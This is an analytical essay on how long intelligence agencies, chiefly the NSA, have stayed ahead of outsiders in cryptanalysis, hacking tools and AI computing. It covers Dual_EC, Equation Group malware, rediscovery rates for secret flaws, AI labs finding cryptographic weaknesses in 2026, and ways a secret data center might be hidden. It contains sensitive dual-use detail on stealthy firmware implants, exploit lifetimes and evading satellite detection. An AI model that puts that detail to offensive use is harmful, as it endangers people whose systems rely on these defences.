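| Flaw in Clipper's escrow | Unknown | 1994 | None shown | Nothing |
| Attack on 31 rounds of Skipjack | Unknown | 1998 | None shown | Nothing |
| Dual_EC back door | June 2006 | August 2007 | 1 year 2 months | That the NSA had k when the standard appeared |
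| MD5 collisions of the kind in Flame | February 2010 | May 2007 | −2 years 9 months | That a state made Flame and had no earlier attack |

In the table, the lead for Dual_EC ends when outsiders suspected the back door. If the lead is counted until the leaked documents confirmed the back door, it was about seven years.

Part of the apparent decline arises because outsiders learn about a lead only after it ends. A 16-year lead that began in 2012 would last until 2028, so nobody outside would know about it yet. Any recent leads in the table are therefore bound to be short.

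According to Koblitz and Menezes, people who had seen the leaked documents found no evidence that the NSA was ahead of outsiders in factoring or in elliptic curve discrete logarithms. But Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that the documents contained very little about code-breaking, and that the agency guards its successes in this area more closely than almost anything else. The better evidence of a narrowing lead is that academics analyzed Skipjack quickly and published the MD5 attack before anyone is known to have used it.

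### What the AI labs found in 2026

By 2026 the NSA's competitors included AI models. That year Anthropic published two attacks that its Mythos model had found. One roughly halved the bits of security of HAWK, a signature scheme being considered as a future standard. The other slightly improved on a 2013 attack against a weakened version of AES, the standard cipher that replaced DES. The cryptographer Matthew Green noted in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* that the HAWK attack required no fundamentally new mathematics, and that the model had applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone before it. There are too few cryptanalysts to do this for every system, so Green expected AI to find much more.

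VandeHei reports that the labs and the administration had been privately discussing encryption since the summer. On November 30 *The Information* reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to the article as quoted in int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026). The off-limits problems included factoring and discrete logarithms, whose difficulty protects most internet traffic.

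On December 2 the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography because, it said, AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Post-quantum cryptography consists of encryption and signature methods designed to withstand quantum computers. In a joint statement with two other government bodies, reported in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agency said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* (Sabin, 2026) noted that the agency named neither the companies nor the algorithms.

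Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed their part on December 5. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and promptly reported them to the government. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always been there. The companies did not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

These findings are separate from the lattice attack that Anthropic published on November 30. The main post-quantum standards are based on lattices, so the publication caused some alarm. But Sabin reports that independent cryptographers found the new attack even less practical than existing ones. The two companies say the weaknesses they reported privately are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the post-quantum standards.

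Many experts suspect that the private findings concern elliptic curves with 256-bit keys, especially P-256, a government-approved curve in wide use on the internet. Valsorda (2026) notes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two larger ones, P-384 and P-521, but did not tell them to look for RSA. Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, concludes from this that the 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Bruce Schneier, another prominent cryptographer, drew a similar conclusion in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) and later added that a reliable source had told him P-256 was "broken". Cryptographers call a system broken if any attack on it takes less effort than expected, even if the attack is impractical.

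The inference from the instructions is weaker than it looks. The NSA had dropped P-256 from its list a decade earlier, so its absence was not new. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, also notes that the agency usually recommends only one algorithm of each broad type, and that leaving out the others does not mean they are insecure. People who received briefings also do not all name the same target. Sabin and Olson (2026), in *Tech giants join U.S. in urgent encryption warning*, report that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, advised administrators to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were at risk.

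### Surprise or rediscovery

If the labs told the NSA something new, the agency was behind them in its own specialty. VandeHei reports that the NSA was alarmed and issued its public warning sooner than even the companies had expected, which supports this reading.

Andy Wang, by contrast, suspects in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (2026) that the NSA has known of an expensive but feasible attack on 256-bit curves since at least 2015. In Wang's account, the agency kept quiet because the attack was useful for spying, and spoke up only when it became clear that AI models could find it too. If so, the NSA had a lead of at least eleven years.

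Wang's first premise is a change to the NSA's list of approved algorithms. In 2005 the agency approved P-256 for information classified up to Secret and P-384 for Top Secret. In August 2015 it dropped P-256, kept P-384, and allowed RSA with 3,072-bit keys. The change was odd because 3,072-bit RSA is about as strong as P-256 against the best published attacks.

A secret attack would explain the choice neatly. The best published method for a curve with n points takes about √n steps, which is 2^128 for P-256. Koblitz and Menezes considered whether the NSA might have a method that takes only the cube root of n:

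| System | Best published attack | With a cube-root attack on curves |
|---|---|---|
| P-256 | 2^128 | 2^85 |
| P-384 | 2^192 | 2^128 |
| RSA, 3,072 bits | 2^128 | 2^128 |

With such an attack, P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA would be equally strong and P-256 far too weak, which matches the 2015 list. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange published a cube-root method in 2013, but it first needs about n^(2/3) steps of computation, or 2^171 for P-256, so it is useless in practice. Koblitz and Menezes thought it conceivable that the NSA had found a version that needs much less preparation, or that the agency feared one might exist.

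A more ordinary possibility is that the NSA wanted all its users to meet the Top Secret standard for curves, but tolerated RSA because so many old systems used it. Koblitz and Menezes also suggest that it may have worried about faster computers and small improvements to known attacks over the next few decades.

The second premise concerns the advice that came with the new list. Citing progress in quantum computing, the NSA told vendors who still used RSA not to spend much on moving to elliptic curves and to prepare for post-quantum methods instead. Wang objects that a large quantum computer would also break RSA, so the threat was no reason to turn away from elliptic curves in particular.

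But it did give vendors a reason to avoid paying for two upgrades. A vendor that moved from RSA to curves in 2016 would soon have had to move again, because a quantum computer could break both systems. An NSA official gave a company much the same explanation at the time, saying the agency had been thinking of government departments with small security budgets. Koblitz and Menezes found this unconvincing as advice to businesses, but later events fit the explanation fairly well. The government spent years developing post-quantum standards in an open process and released them in 2024, as the computer scientist Steven Bellovin recounts in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). In June 2026 the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for agencies to move their most valuable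 systems. The NSA was still citing quantum computers when it announced further measures that autumn.

Koblitz and Menezes found little evidence for two other possible motives for the 2015 statement. One was that the NSA might have been able to break RSA and wanted people to keep using it, and the other was that it hoped to lure Russia and China into wasting money on quantum computers. They also suggested that the NSA wanted to distance itself from elliptic curves after the Dual_EC scandal. The agency had released the statement without consulting the government's standards institute, and even researchers in its own defensive branch were surprised. A public-relations decision would explain this better than a carefully managed response to a secret attack, although compartmentalization could also have kept those researchers from knowing about an attack.

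Wang's third premise is that the NSA and GCHQ opposed hybrids, which combine an elliptic curve with a post-quantum method so that an attacker has to break both. If curves were already weak, they would add little protection. But in December 2026 the NSA allowed a hybrid that includes a 256-bit curve. Valsorda takes this as a sign that the agency had opposed hybrids for simplicity, as it had said. The change doesn't refute Wang, since adding a weak curve to a strong post-quantum method does no harm, but it makes the earlier opposition poor evidence that the agencies secretly knew curves were weak.

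The last premise is the strongest. In the December advisory, the NSA told operators who could not yet use post-quantum methods to fall back on the 2015 list, which includes P-384. Wang asks how the agency could be confident that an attack it had only just learned of would not soon extend to larger curves. An agency that had studied the attack for a decade would know whether it could be extended.

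The NSA may not have been so confident. Operators who can't yet install post-quantum methods have to use something, and Valsorda describes P-384 and RSA only as stopgaps that might hold for now. Wang imagines that the NSA learned of the attack a few weeks before the advisory, but VandeHei dates the discussions to the summer, so the agency had longer to study the problem.

Koblitz and Menezes doubted in 2015 that the NSA could break elliptic curves, because no such attack appeared in the leaked documents and because they found it hard to believe that outsiders would have missed a general attack for decades. The second reason is now much weaker, since the AI labs have found weaknesses in widely used mathematics that outsiders had missed. If these weaknesses are in elliptic curves, someone at the NSA could have found them earlier.

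Their final reason is still somewhat persuasive. The NSA had approved P-256 for protecting American secrets, which would have been reckless if it knew of a flaw that Russia or China might also find. So if Wang is right, the agency most likely made its discovery between 2005 and 2015, then protected the government's systems and left everyone else exposed.

It is now much less likely that the NSA planted a weakness in the elliptic curve P-256. Its mathematicians generated the curve in the late 1990s from a seed, a starting number whose origin remained unexplained for decades. Some people suspected that they had tried many seeds until one gave a weak curve. Koblitz and Menezes calculated that if one otherwise sound curve in 2^40 were secretly weak, the search would have taken about 2^48 seeds. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers discovered that the seeds came from an ordinary random number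 generator started with the date and time. Valsorda checked this by rebuilding the procedure (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). For unknown reasons, about half of the valid seeds it produces never became published curves, but choosing between roughly two seeds per curve would give far too few tries to find such a rare weakness.

Much of what happened in 2026 fits equally well whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses or had just learned of them. In either case, it would withhold the details and ask the labs to stop work, to keep the method from spreading if it already knew or to gain time to protect its systems if it didn't. It would also tell people to replace the vulnerable systems, because two labs had found the weaknesses separately and others were likely to follow. Even the alarm VandeHei describes proves little, since the NSA could have known the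 mathematics and still been shocked that AI could find it.

The simpler explanation is that the attack surprised the NSA, because this doesn't require a secret that survived for eleven years, and each of the agency's choices in 2015 has a plausible ordinary reason. But those choices fit together unusually well if the NSA already knew of an attack, and nobody has confirmed either account. As Soghoian writes, only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA knew. If details of the attack are ever published, they might help. An attack that makes P-256 unsafe but leaves P-384 about as strong as 3,072-bit RSA would support Wang. One that also badly weakens P-384 would count against him, because the NSA had relied on that curve for Top Secret information.

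### The pause and the proposed restrictions

The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency, according to a *New York Times* report summarized in Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). Reuters, in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), reported that Google had also paused at the NSA's request, that its work had almost stopped in November, and that Anthropic had been waiting since October. One of Reuters's two anonymous sources estimated that Anthropic had lost nearly two months.

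The same source mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap applies to cryptography, and if Chinese labs kept working, a two-month pause would use up about two-thirds of the American lead. Both conditions are uncertain, and a general gap between models is weak evidence of who is ahead on a particular mathematical problem.

The NSA is considering longer-lasting controls under which AI company staff would need security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, commercial users would find it harder to use models to look for weaknesses, and the agency would get a first look at any significant code-breaking results. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Even if the NSA's own mathematicians had found nothing, a first look would put the agency ahead of everyone except the lab that made the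 discovery.

Clearances would also shut out some of the researchers. Many of the labs' experts are not American, and one of Reuters's sources said some could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still said the government was right to decide how such research should proceed and who should see the results. But in their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

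Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies would be free to do the work Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. IBM and the NSA did keep differential cryptanalysis to themselves for 16 years, but few outsiders were then looking for attacks on ciphers. In 2026 two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, and foreign labs can probably do the same once their models are good enough. A short delay could still help if it gives people time to replace vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

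## The Equation Group's hacking tools and how long their lead lasted

An agency can read foreign messages for years without revealing how it broke the cipher, but its hacking tools have to run on the target's computer, where somebody may eventually find them. This has let outsiders date several American leads in hacking from the tools themselves and, in two cases, see when a rival got the tools.

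### The tools that Kaspersky found

Most of this evidence concerns the Equation Group, the most advanced hackers that the Russian security company Kaspersky had ever seen. Kaspersky gave them the name in February 2015 because of their fondness for encryption. According to its report *Equation Group* (2015), they had been active since 2001 and perhaps since 1996. The company counted more than 500 victims in over 30 countries, including governments, telephone companies, nuclear researchers and Islamic activists, and thought it was probably seeing only a small part of the group's activity.

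Kaspersky's report did not mention the NSA (Woodward, 2015, *Malware infecting hard disk firmware remained hidden for 15 years*), but journalists soon did. *Equation Group Multiple Malware Program, NSA Implicated* (Ferguson, 2015) reposted a Reuters story of February 16 that attributed the group's hard-drive spyware to the agency. One clue was the codename GROK, which Kaspersky found in a tool that records keystrokes and which NSA documents that *Der Spiegel* had published used for a similar program. The link became stronger in 2017, when the NSA reportedly warned Microsoft about a flaw that the group's tools relied on. CBS News notes that Symantec and other security companies use "Equation Group" to refer to the NSA.

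The most impressive tool reprogrammed a hard drive's firmware, the software that runs on the drive's own small computer. Someone who controls the firmware can hide data in a part of the disk that the user cannot see, and can keep malware on the machine even if the owner erases the disk and reinstalls everything. The owner is unlikely to notice because, as Kaspersky explains, any check of the firmware relies on the firmware itself. The company recovered two versions of the tool, one apparently from 2010 that worked on six categories of drive and one from 2013 that worked on twelve. Kaspersky found only a few victims and concluded that the group saved the tool for its most valuable targets.

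Public researchers did something comparable in 2013. That summer, the Dutch hobbyist Jeroen Domburg showed hackers at an outdoor conference how he had altered a drive's firmware. In December, *Implementation and implications of a stealth hard-drive backdoor* (Zaddach, Kurmus and colleagues, 2013) described compromising a commercial drive using only public information and reverse engineering (studying a product to work out how it functions). The altered firmware could replace chosen data as the computer saved it, with a loss of speed of less than 1%, according to the conference's abstract.

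The academics managed without the manufacturer's secret source code, which casts doubt on a claim Costin Raiu of Kaspersky made in 2015. Raiu thought the Equation Group must have had such code, because public data would not have been enough, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did the NSA embed spyware in your computer?* But the academics worked on one commercial drive, and Kaspersky says the group's tool handled more than a dozen popular brands, so inside information may still have saved the group a great deal of work.

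The lead was about three years counting from 2010, and probably longer, since the 2010 module was already version 3.0.1. The lead in knowledge had ended by the time Kaspersky exposed the tool. In a comment on Schneier's *The Equation Group's Sophisticated Hacking and Exploitation Tools* (2015), the security researcher Nicholas Weaver wrote that such attacks were already "the stuff of Ph.D. theses" and guessed that somebody would demonstrate a complete attack within about two weeks. Outsiders still lacked a reliable product that worked on most of the drives a spy might come across.

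Fanny, a worm from 2008, used two zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not know about and has not fixed. One let the worm spread from USB sticks to computers, and the other gave it control of the system. It spread mainly in the Middle East and Asia, and Kaspersky thinks it was built to map networks that had no internet connection. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear program, later used the same two flaws. Kaspersky concluded that the Equation Group and Stuxnet's developers were either the same people or close partners.

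Kaspersky's *A Fanny Equation* dates the Fanny worm to July 28, 2008. Microsoft fixed one of the two flaws it exploited in June 2009, and outsiders learned of the other in mid-2010 while investigating Stuxnet. The Equation Group's leads were therefore about eleven months and two years. They could have been shorter, because Kaspersky had a copy of Fanny by December 2008. But the worm passed for ordinary criminal malware, apparently because its developers had made part of it imitate a common criminal program, and nobody examined it closely until 2014.

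### How the lead ended

In August 2016, unknown people calling themselves the Shadow Brokers began publishing Equation Group tools and offered the rest to the highest bidder. Their most damaging release came on April 14, 2017, according to CERT-EU (2019), the European Union's computer emergency team. Current and former officials described the leaks as catastrophic for the NSA in a *New York Times* report, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser carried as *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*. One former NSA hacker said whoever wrote the group's messages knew things about operations that most of his own colleagues did not.

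The April release included EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers over a network. The NSA had used it for more than five years, according to a *Washington Post* article summarized in Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*. During that time, some officials asked whether the flaw was so dangerous that the agency should reveal it. The NSA told Microsoft only when it feared that the Shadow Brokers would publish the tool, and Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, a month before the leak.

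Many computer owners had not installed the fix by May, when the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread around the world. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the loss of the tool to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the military (Fortune, 2017).

Outsiders had found few of these flaws on their own. In *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities against Windows in the NSA Tools Released by the Shadow Brokers* (2017), Schneier counted five serious zero-days against Windows in the leak. Someone else had discovered one by 2014. Microsoft fixed the other four only after the NSA warned it, and Schneier wrote that nobody had independently discovered them. A reader objected that Schneier could know only that nobody had announced finding them.

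The objection was a good one, because Chinese hackers were already using one of the flaws. Symantec's 2019 report *Buckeye* describes an attack on a target in Hong Kong on March 31, 2016, more than a year before the April 2017 leak. A group that Symantec calls Buckeye broke in with its own program and installed a version of an Equation Group back door. Symantec names no countries, but CERT-EU describes Buckeye as Chinese.

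Buckeye's program used the same Windows flaw as two of the leaked tools, combined with a second zero-day that was apparently Buckeye's own. The group never used the Equation Group's software for managing the tools, which suggests that it did not have the whole collection. Symantec's best guess is that Buckeye recorded the network traffic from an Equation Group attack and rebuilt the tools from it, which would mean that the Equation Group exposed its tools by using them.

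A second Chinese group had the tools even earlier. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), from the security company Check Point, examined a Windows zero-day that Microsoft had attributed to APT31. The program that exploited it collected many details about the victim's version of Windows but used only three, as if its developers had copied code they did not need. Itkin and Cohen searched for other programs with the same unusual table of settings and found two in the Shadow Brokers leak. They concluded that APT31 had obtained the Equation Group's actual files and copied one of the tools in 2014.

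The Equation Group had that tool by 2013, so it had the flaw to itself for about a year. The flaw became public in 2017 because the American defense company Lockheed Martin caught the Chinese copy and reported it to Microsoft. Lockheed's discovery suggests that APT31 had used the copy against an American target.

| Capability | Equation Group had it by | A rival had it by | Public field | Lead over the public |
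|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprogramming hard drives | 2010 | Unknown | 2013 | About 3 years |
| Fanny's USB flaw | July 2008 | Unknown | Mid-2010 | About 2 years |
| Fanny's other flaw | July 2008 | Unknown | June 2009 | About 11 months |
| EternalBlue | Early 2012 | Unknown | March 2017 | More than 5 years |
| Flaw that Buckeye used | March 2016 | March 2016 | March 2017 | At least 1 year |
| Flaw that APT31 used | 2013 | 2014 | March 2017 | About 4 years |

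A state can therefore be years ahead of the public but only months ahead of another state. Borrowing also went in both directions. Kaspersky found that the Equation Group had captured a tool from the hackers behind Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and other companies, and used it against government users in Afghanistan. Anyone who obtains the files of a finished tool can skip most of the research that went into it.

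### How long secret flaws last

Theft and careless use ended some of these leads, but somebody else can also find a well-guarded flaw independently. The yearly chance of this is called the rediscovery rate. The rate matters when the US government decides whether to report a flaw to the software's maker or keep it for spying, because a flaw that others will soon find is less useful and more dangerous to keep.

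Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND Corporation study, gives the best evidence on the kind of flaws that agencies use. A private group of researchers, identified as BUSBY, gave RAND data on more than 200 zero-days and the exploits (attack programs) they had built for them between 2002 and 2016. The exploits stayed unknown to the public for an average of 6.9 years, though a quarter lasted less than a year and a half and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the flaws in the stockpile.

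Those two results are not fully consistent. If a constant 5.7% of flaws became public each year, they would last 17 years on average, whereas an average life of 6.9 years corresponds to a yearly loss of about 13.5%. One reason may be that 5.7% is a median across years that varied widely. Flaws can also become public without rediscovery, for example when the person who found one publishes it. Estimates of how long a secret will last are therefore probably too long if they use the 5.7% figure.

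Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found a higher rediscovery rate using a different method. They looked at 2,679 mostly serious flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. At least two separate parties had reported 340 of them, or 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and only 3.5% for OpenSSL. OpenSSL's records are patchy, though. They list one discoverer for the Heartbleed flaw, which two teams found within days of each other.

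The first version of the paper put the overall rediscovery rate at 15% to 20%. It also suggested that up to a third of all zero-days that defenders catch in use might be flaws that the US government had kept secret and others had rediscovered (Schneier 2017, *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*). The researchers then found that some of the Chrome duplicates came from Google's automatic testing software or from one person reporting the same flaw repeatedly. They corrected the rates and dropped the estimate about government flaws, because nobody outside the government knows how those flaws differ from others.

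The datasets differ mainly in who was looking for flaws and what they were looking for. Herr and colleagues counted flaws that people had reported to a software maker, often for a reward. Many people hunt for such flaws with similar tools, so they often find the same ones. BUSBY kept the flaws it collected private and chose them for use in attacks. Ablon and Bogart suggest that groups like it look in different places and rely more on manual analysis. About 60% of BUSBY's flaws were in closed-source software, mostly from Microsoft, whereas Herr and colleagues studied only open-source programs.

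Herr and colleagues could also count a second report only if it came before the maker published a fix, because there is little reason to send one afterward. Their method therefore misses flaws that take years to rediscover. RAND's data are probably closer to an intelligence agency's stock, but they come from a single group, and only 127 of the flaws had dates good enough to estimate average life. In the Shadow Brokers leak, one of five serious flaws was rediscovered. That 20% rate also comes from a small sample, which covers an unknown number of years and an unknown share of what the NSA had.

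Even a low rate matters for a tool that depends on several flaws. Stuxnet used four zero-days. If each of four flaws has a 94.3% chance of surviving a year, and rediscoveries are independent, the chance that all four survive for three years is

0.943^(4 × 3) = 0.943^12 ≈ 49%

Higher rates reduce the chance quickly:

| Yearly loss per flaw | Basis | One flaw lasts 3 years | All four last 3 years |
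|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart, yearly rediscovery | 84% | 49% |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, all software | 67% | 20% |
| 13.5% | Ablon and Bogart, average life | 65% | 18% |
| 21.9% | Herr and colleagues, Android | 48% | 5% |
| 50% | Hypothetical | 13% | 0.02% |

These odds are somewhat too pessimistic because they assume that each flaw is lost independently of the others. Researchers who find one flaw in a program tend to look for others nearby, so losses come in clusters. One tool may lose three flaws at once, which is no worse for its owner than losing one, while other tools lose none.

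An agency can also replace the exploits it loses. BUSBY's researchers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw they had found into a working exploit. Ablon and Bogart thought a few spares might be enough for an attacker. They found no feature of a flaw that reliably predicted a long life, so an agency cannot pick out the durable ones and has to keep finding more.

### Whether AI is shortening the life of secrets

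These measurements end in 2016 and 2017, before AI could find serious flaws in large numbers. By 2026 Anthropic was holding back a model because of its hacking abilities, so the rediscovery rate may well have risen since, though it's impossible to tell by how much from the older figures.

Finding twice as many flaws would not necessarily double the rate at which others discover secret ones, because some of the extra flaws would be in new software and many would probably be too minor to interest an intelligence agency. If AI did double that rate for every secret flaw, the chance that all four of a tool's flaws last three years would be 0.49 × 0.49, or about 24%. The rate would have to rise almost twelvefold to reach the hypothetical 50% a year.

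AI could have a larger effect on the rediscovery rate than on the number of flaws. If Ablon and Bogart are right that private groups keep their secrets partly by searching differently from everyone else, they lose some of that protection when everyone searches with similar models. A model can also go through old and obscure code that people find too tedious to read, and EternalBlue's long life shows how much such code might contain. But each repair leaves fewer easy flaws for the next person to find. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) found that discovering and fixing flaws in Chrome and Firefox makes it harder for attackers to find any.

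This benefit depends on fixing flaws, which can take longer than finding them. Even in 2017, Herr and colleagues noted that the volume of reports could overwhelm software makers, and that users often put off installing fixes for months. If AI finds a flaw that an agency has kept secret, the agency loses its exclusive knowledge, but its tool still works until a fix reaches the target. WannaCry, for example, spread two months after Microsoft had released a fix.

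AI is therefore likely to end an agency's exclusive knowledge of a flaw before it ends the flaw's usefulness. An agency that has 100 secret flaws and loses 5.7% of them a year has to find about six new ones annually to replace them. If AI raised that rate to 50%, the agency would have to find 50 a year, while competing with companies that may have better AI for the search.

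## Computing power: what a hidden program would need

The secret discoveries in cryptography cost almost nothing to make. A general AI model costs far more because developers must run enormous amounts of text and other data through specialized chips, which adjust the model's parameters a little at a time to improve its predictions. An agency that knew a frontier lab's complete training method would still need the chips, a building to house them and electricity to run them.

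### What the chips do

Training a model takes a great many chips working closely together for a long time. Researchers also need chips for experiments, which are usually smaller runs that test which data and methods work. Once the model is finished, the developer needs chips to run copies of it for customers or its own staff.

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about half its computing power in 2025 for research and training and the other half to serve its users, around a billion people. In 2024, most of its computing power for research and training went to experiments rather than final training runs.

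OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of computing capacity at the end of 2025. A state program might have matched the company's research with about half of that, because it could run only a few copies of its model instead of serving a billion users. It would be harder to cut back on experiments. A program that copies another developer's methods can skip most of the trials that failed, but one that wants to get ahead has to find out for itself what works.

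The computing power a hidden program would have to match is also growing fast. OpenAI's rose about 17-fold in two years, and the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

### Who owns the chips and what they cost

Companies own most of this hardware. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the private share of computing power in known AI supercomputers rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. A newer estimate from Epoch AI, which covers AI chips in general, puts the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

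Neither estimate can rule out a secret machine, because a successfully hidden government computer would be missing from the data. But the known trend has a simple cause, since the companies have much more money to spend on chips. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that five technology companies were set to spend as much as $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026.

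The United States spends about an eighth of that on intelligence, through two budgets. The National Intelligence Program pays for all of the CIA and for the NSA's strategic work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the Military Intelligence Program supports military operations. In fiscal 2025, the latest year with published totals for both, Congress appropriated a combined $101.1 billion, according to a table in *In-STeP*, a page from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. That money also has to cover salaries, satellites and everything else the agencies do.

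Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, gives an idea of what one large site costs. It belongs to SpaceXAI, which shares it with Anthropic and another company. The estimates in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* for August 2026 are:

- **Chips:** about 440,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, going by the owner's financial filings. They have the computing power of 1.1 million H100s, the older Nvidia chip that Epoch uses as a unit.
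- **Electricity:** 946 megawatts (MW) for the computers alone. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.
- **Cost:** $35.8 billion.

As a share of the intelligence budget, that is

35.8 / 101.1 ≈ 35%

| Item | Cost | Share of fiscal 2025 intelligence budget |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 in August 2026 | $35.8 billion | 35% |
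| OpenAI's computing in 2026 | About $50 billion | About 49% |
| Colossus 2 in early 2027, as planned | $58.0 billion | 57% |
| Infrastructure spending of five technology companies in 2026 | Up to $828 billion | Up to 819% |

The 35% figure makes one site look less affordable than it is, because a government could spread the cost over several years. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes $38 billion per gigawatt, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for construction. If the servers last five years and the buildings fifteen, Colossus 2 costs about $5.7 billion a year before electricity and staff. The United States could afford that, since it is less than 6% of the intelligence budget.

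Keeping up would be harder. The computing power of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it grows more than fourfold in 15 months. SpaceXAI began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025 and took more than 15 months to reach the size in the example. An agency that set out to match the largest known site, and built just as quickly, would open with less than a quarter of the computing power of the largest site at that time.

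The agencies publish almost nothing about their budgets except the totals, which could include a large purchase. But past budgets left little room for one. ODNI's table, which goes back to 2007, shows that combined appropriations never rose by more than $9.8 billion from one year to the next. A secret equivalent of Colossus 2 would have required deep cuts to other intelligence work or money from another part of the defense budget.

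The fiscal 2027 budget request would leave more room for a hidden program. Congress gave the Military Intelligence Program $30.9 billion for 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026). The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* announced that the administration had asked for $50.0 billion for 2027, but did not state what the extra $19.1 billion was for. ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) lists a further request of $81.9 billion, which brings the total to $131.9 billion. Some of the increase may well be for AI, but a request made in 2026 cannot have paid for a model that already exists.

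### The chip shortage on classified networks

In the spring of 2026, the intelligence agencies did not have enough modern chips even to run the companies' models. *The New York Times* described the shortage in a May story, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*. The newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. The CIA, the NSA and other agencies had too few of these on their classified networks, which are cut off from the public internet and approved for secret data. The shortage made it harder for them to test and use the models. Anthropic's Mythos could also run on older chips, which was one reason the White House let the NSA keep using it.

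The agencies had not budgeted enough in earlier years and could not catch up quickly. Grace Blackwell chips need a lot of electricity and special liquid cooling. Data centers for classified work are physically separate and have stricter security, so a company can't simply convert a commercial one. The agencies could work on some problems on unclassified networks, but former officials said this risked exposing secrets.

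The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy chips and the infrastructure they need, though Congress still had to pass it. It also moved $800 million from other uses to get some capacity sooner. By Epoch's estimates, $9 billion is about what the first stage of Colossus 2 cost. That stage had the computing power of 278,000 H100s, while Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025 and OpenAI about 1.7 million. Even if the NSA had received all the money and used it only for training, it would have had a fraction of either lab's computing power.

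This is fairly strong evidence against a large secret training program at the CIA or the NSA in early 2026. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so an agency with a hidden cluster the size of Colossus 2 could have spared some chips for its analysts. Compartmentalization weakens the argument somewhat, since the managers of a secret program might have refused to share their chips, or the officials who spoke to the *Times* might not have known about the program. The request was secret, which shows that the government can at least begin a purchase of this size out of public view. But current and former officials told reporters about it before Congress had approved the money.

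### How a secret data center could give itself away

A large data center is hard to disguise from above. Epoch looks for cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. Free satellite images show when builders clear the land. Sharper commercial images show the fans on the cooling units. Epoch uses the number and size of these fans to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and therefore how much electricity its computers can use.

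In September 2025, for instance, Epoch counted 121 chillers at Colossus 2 and calculated that they could support 200 MW. A later company filing put the first group of chips at about 210 MW. Epoch estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. It has made larger mistakes. At one Microsoft site, it misidentified the type of cooling equipment and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

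A government could hide some of these signs:

- **Electricity.** SpaceXAI got its site running quickly by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. A secret site could also generate its own power and do without a conspicuous connection to the grid. But the turbines themselves are visible, and they normally need an air-quality permit, which many local governments put online.
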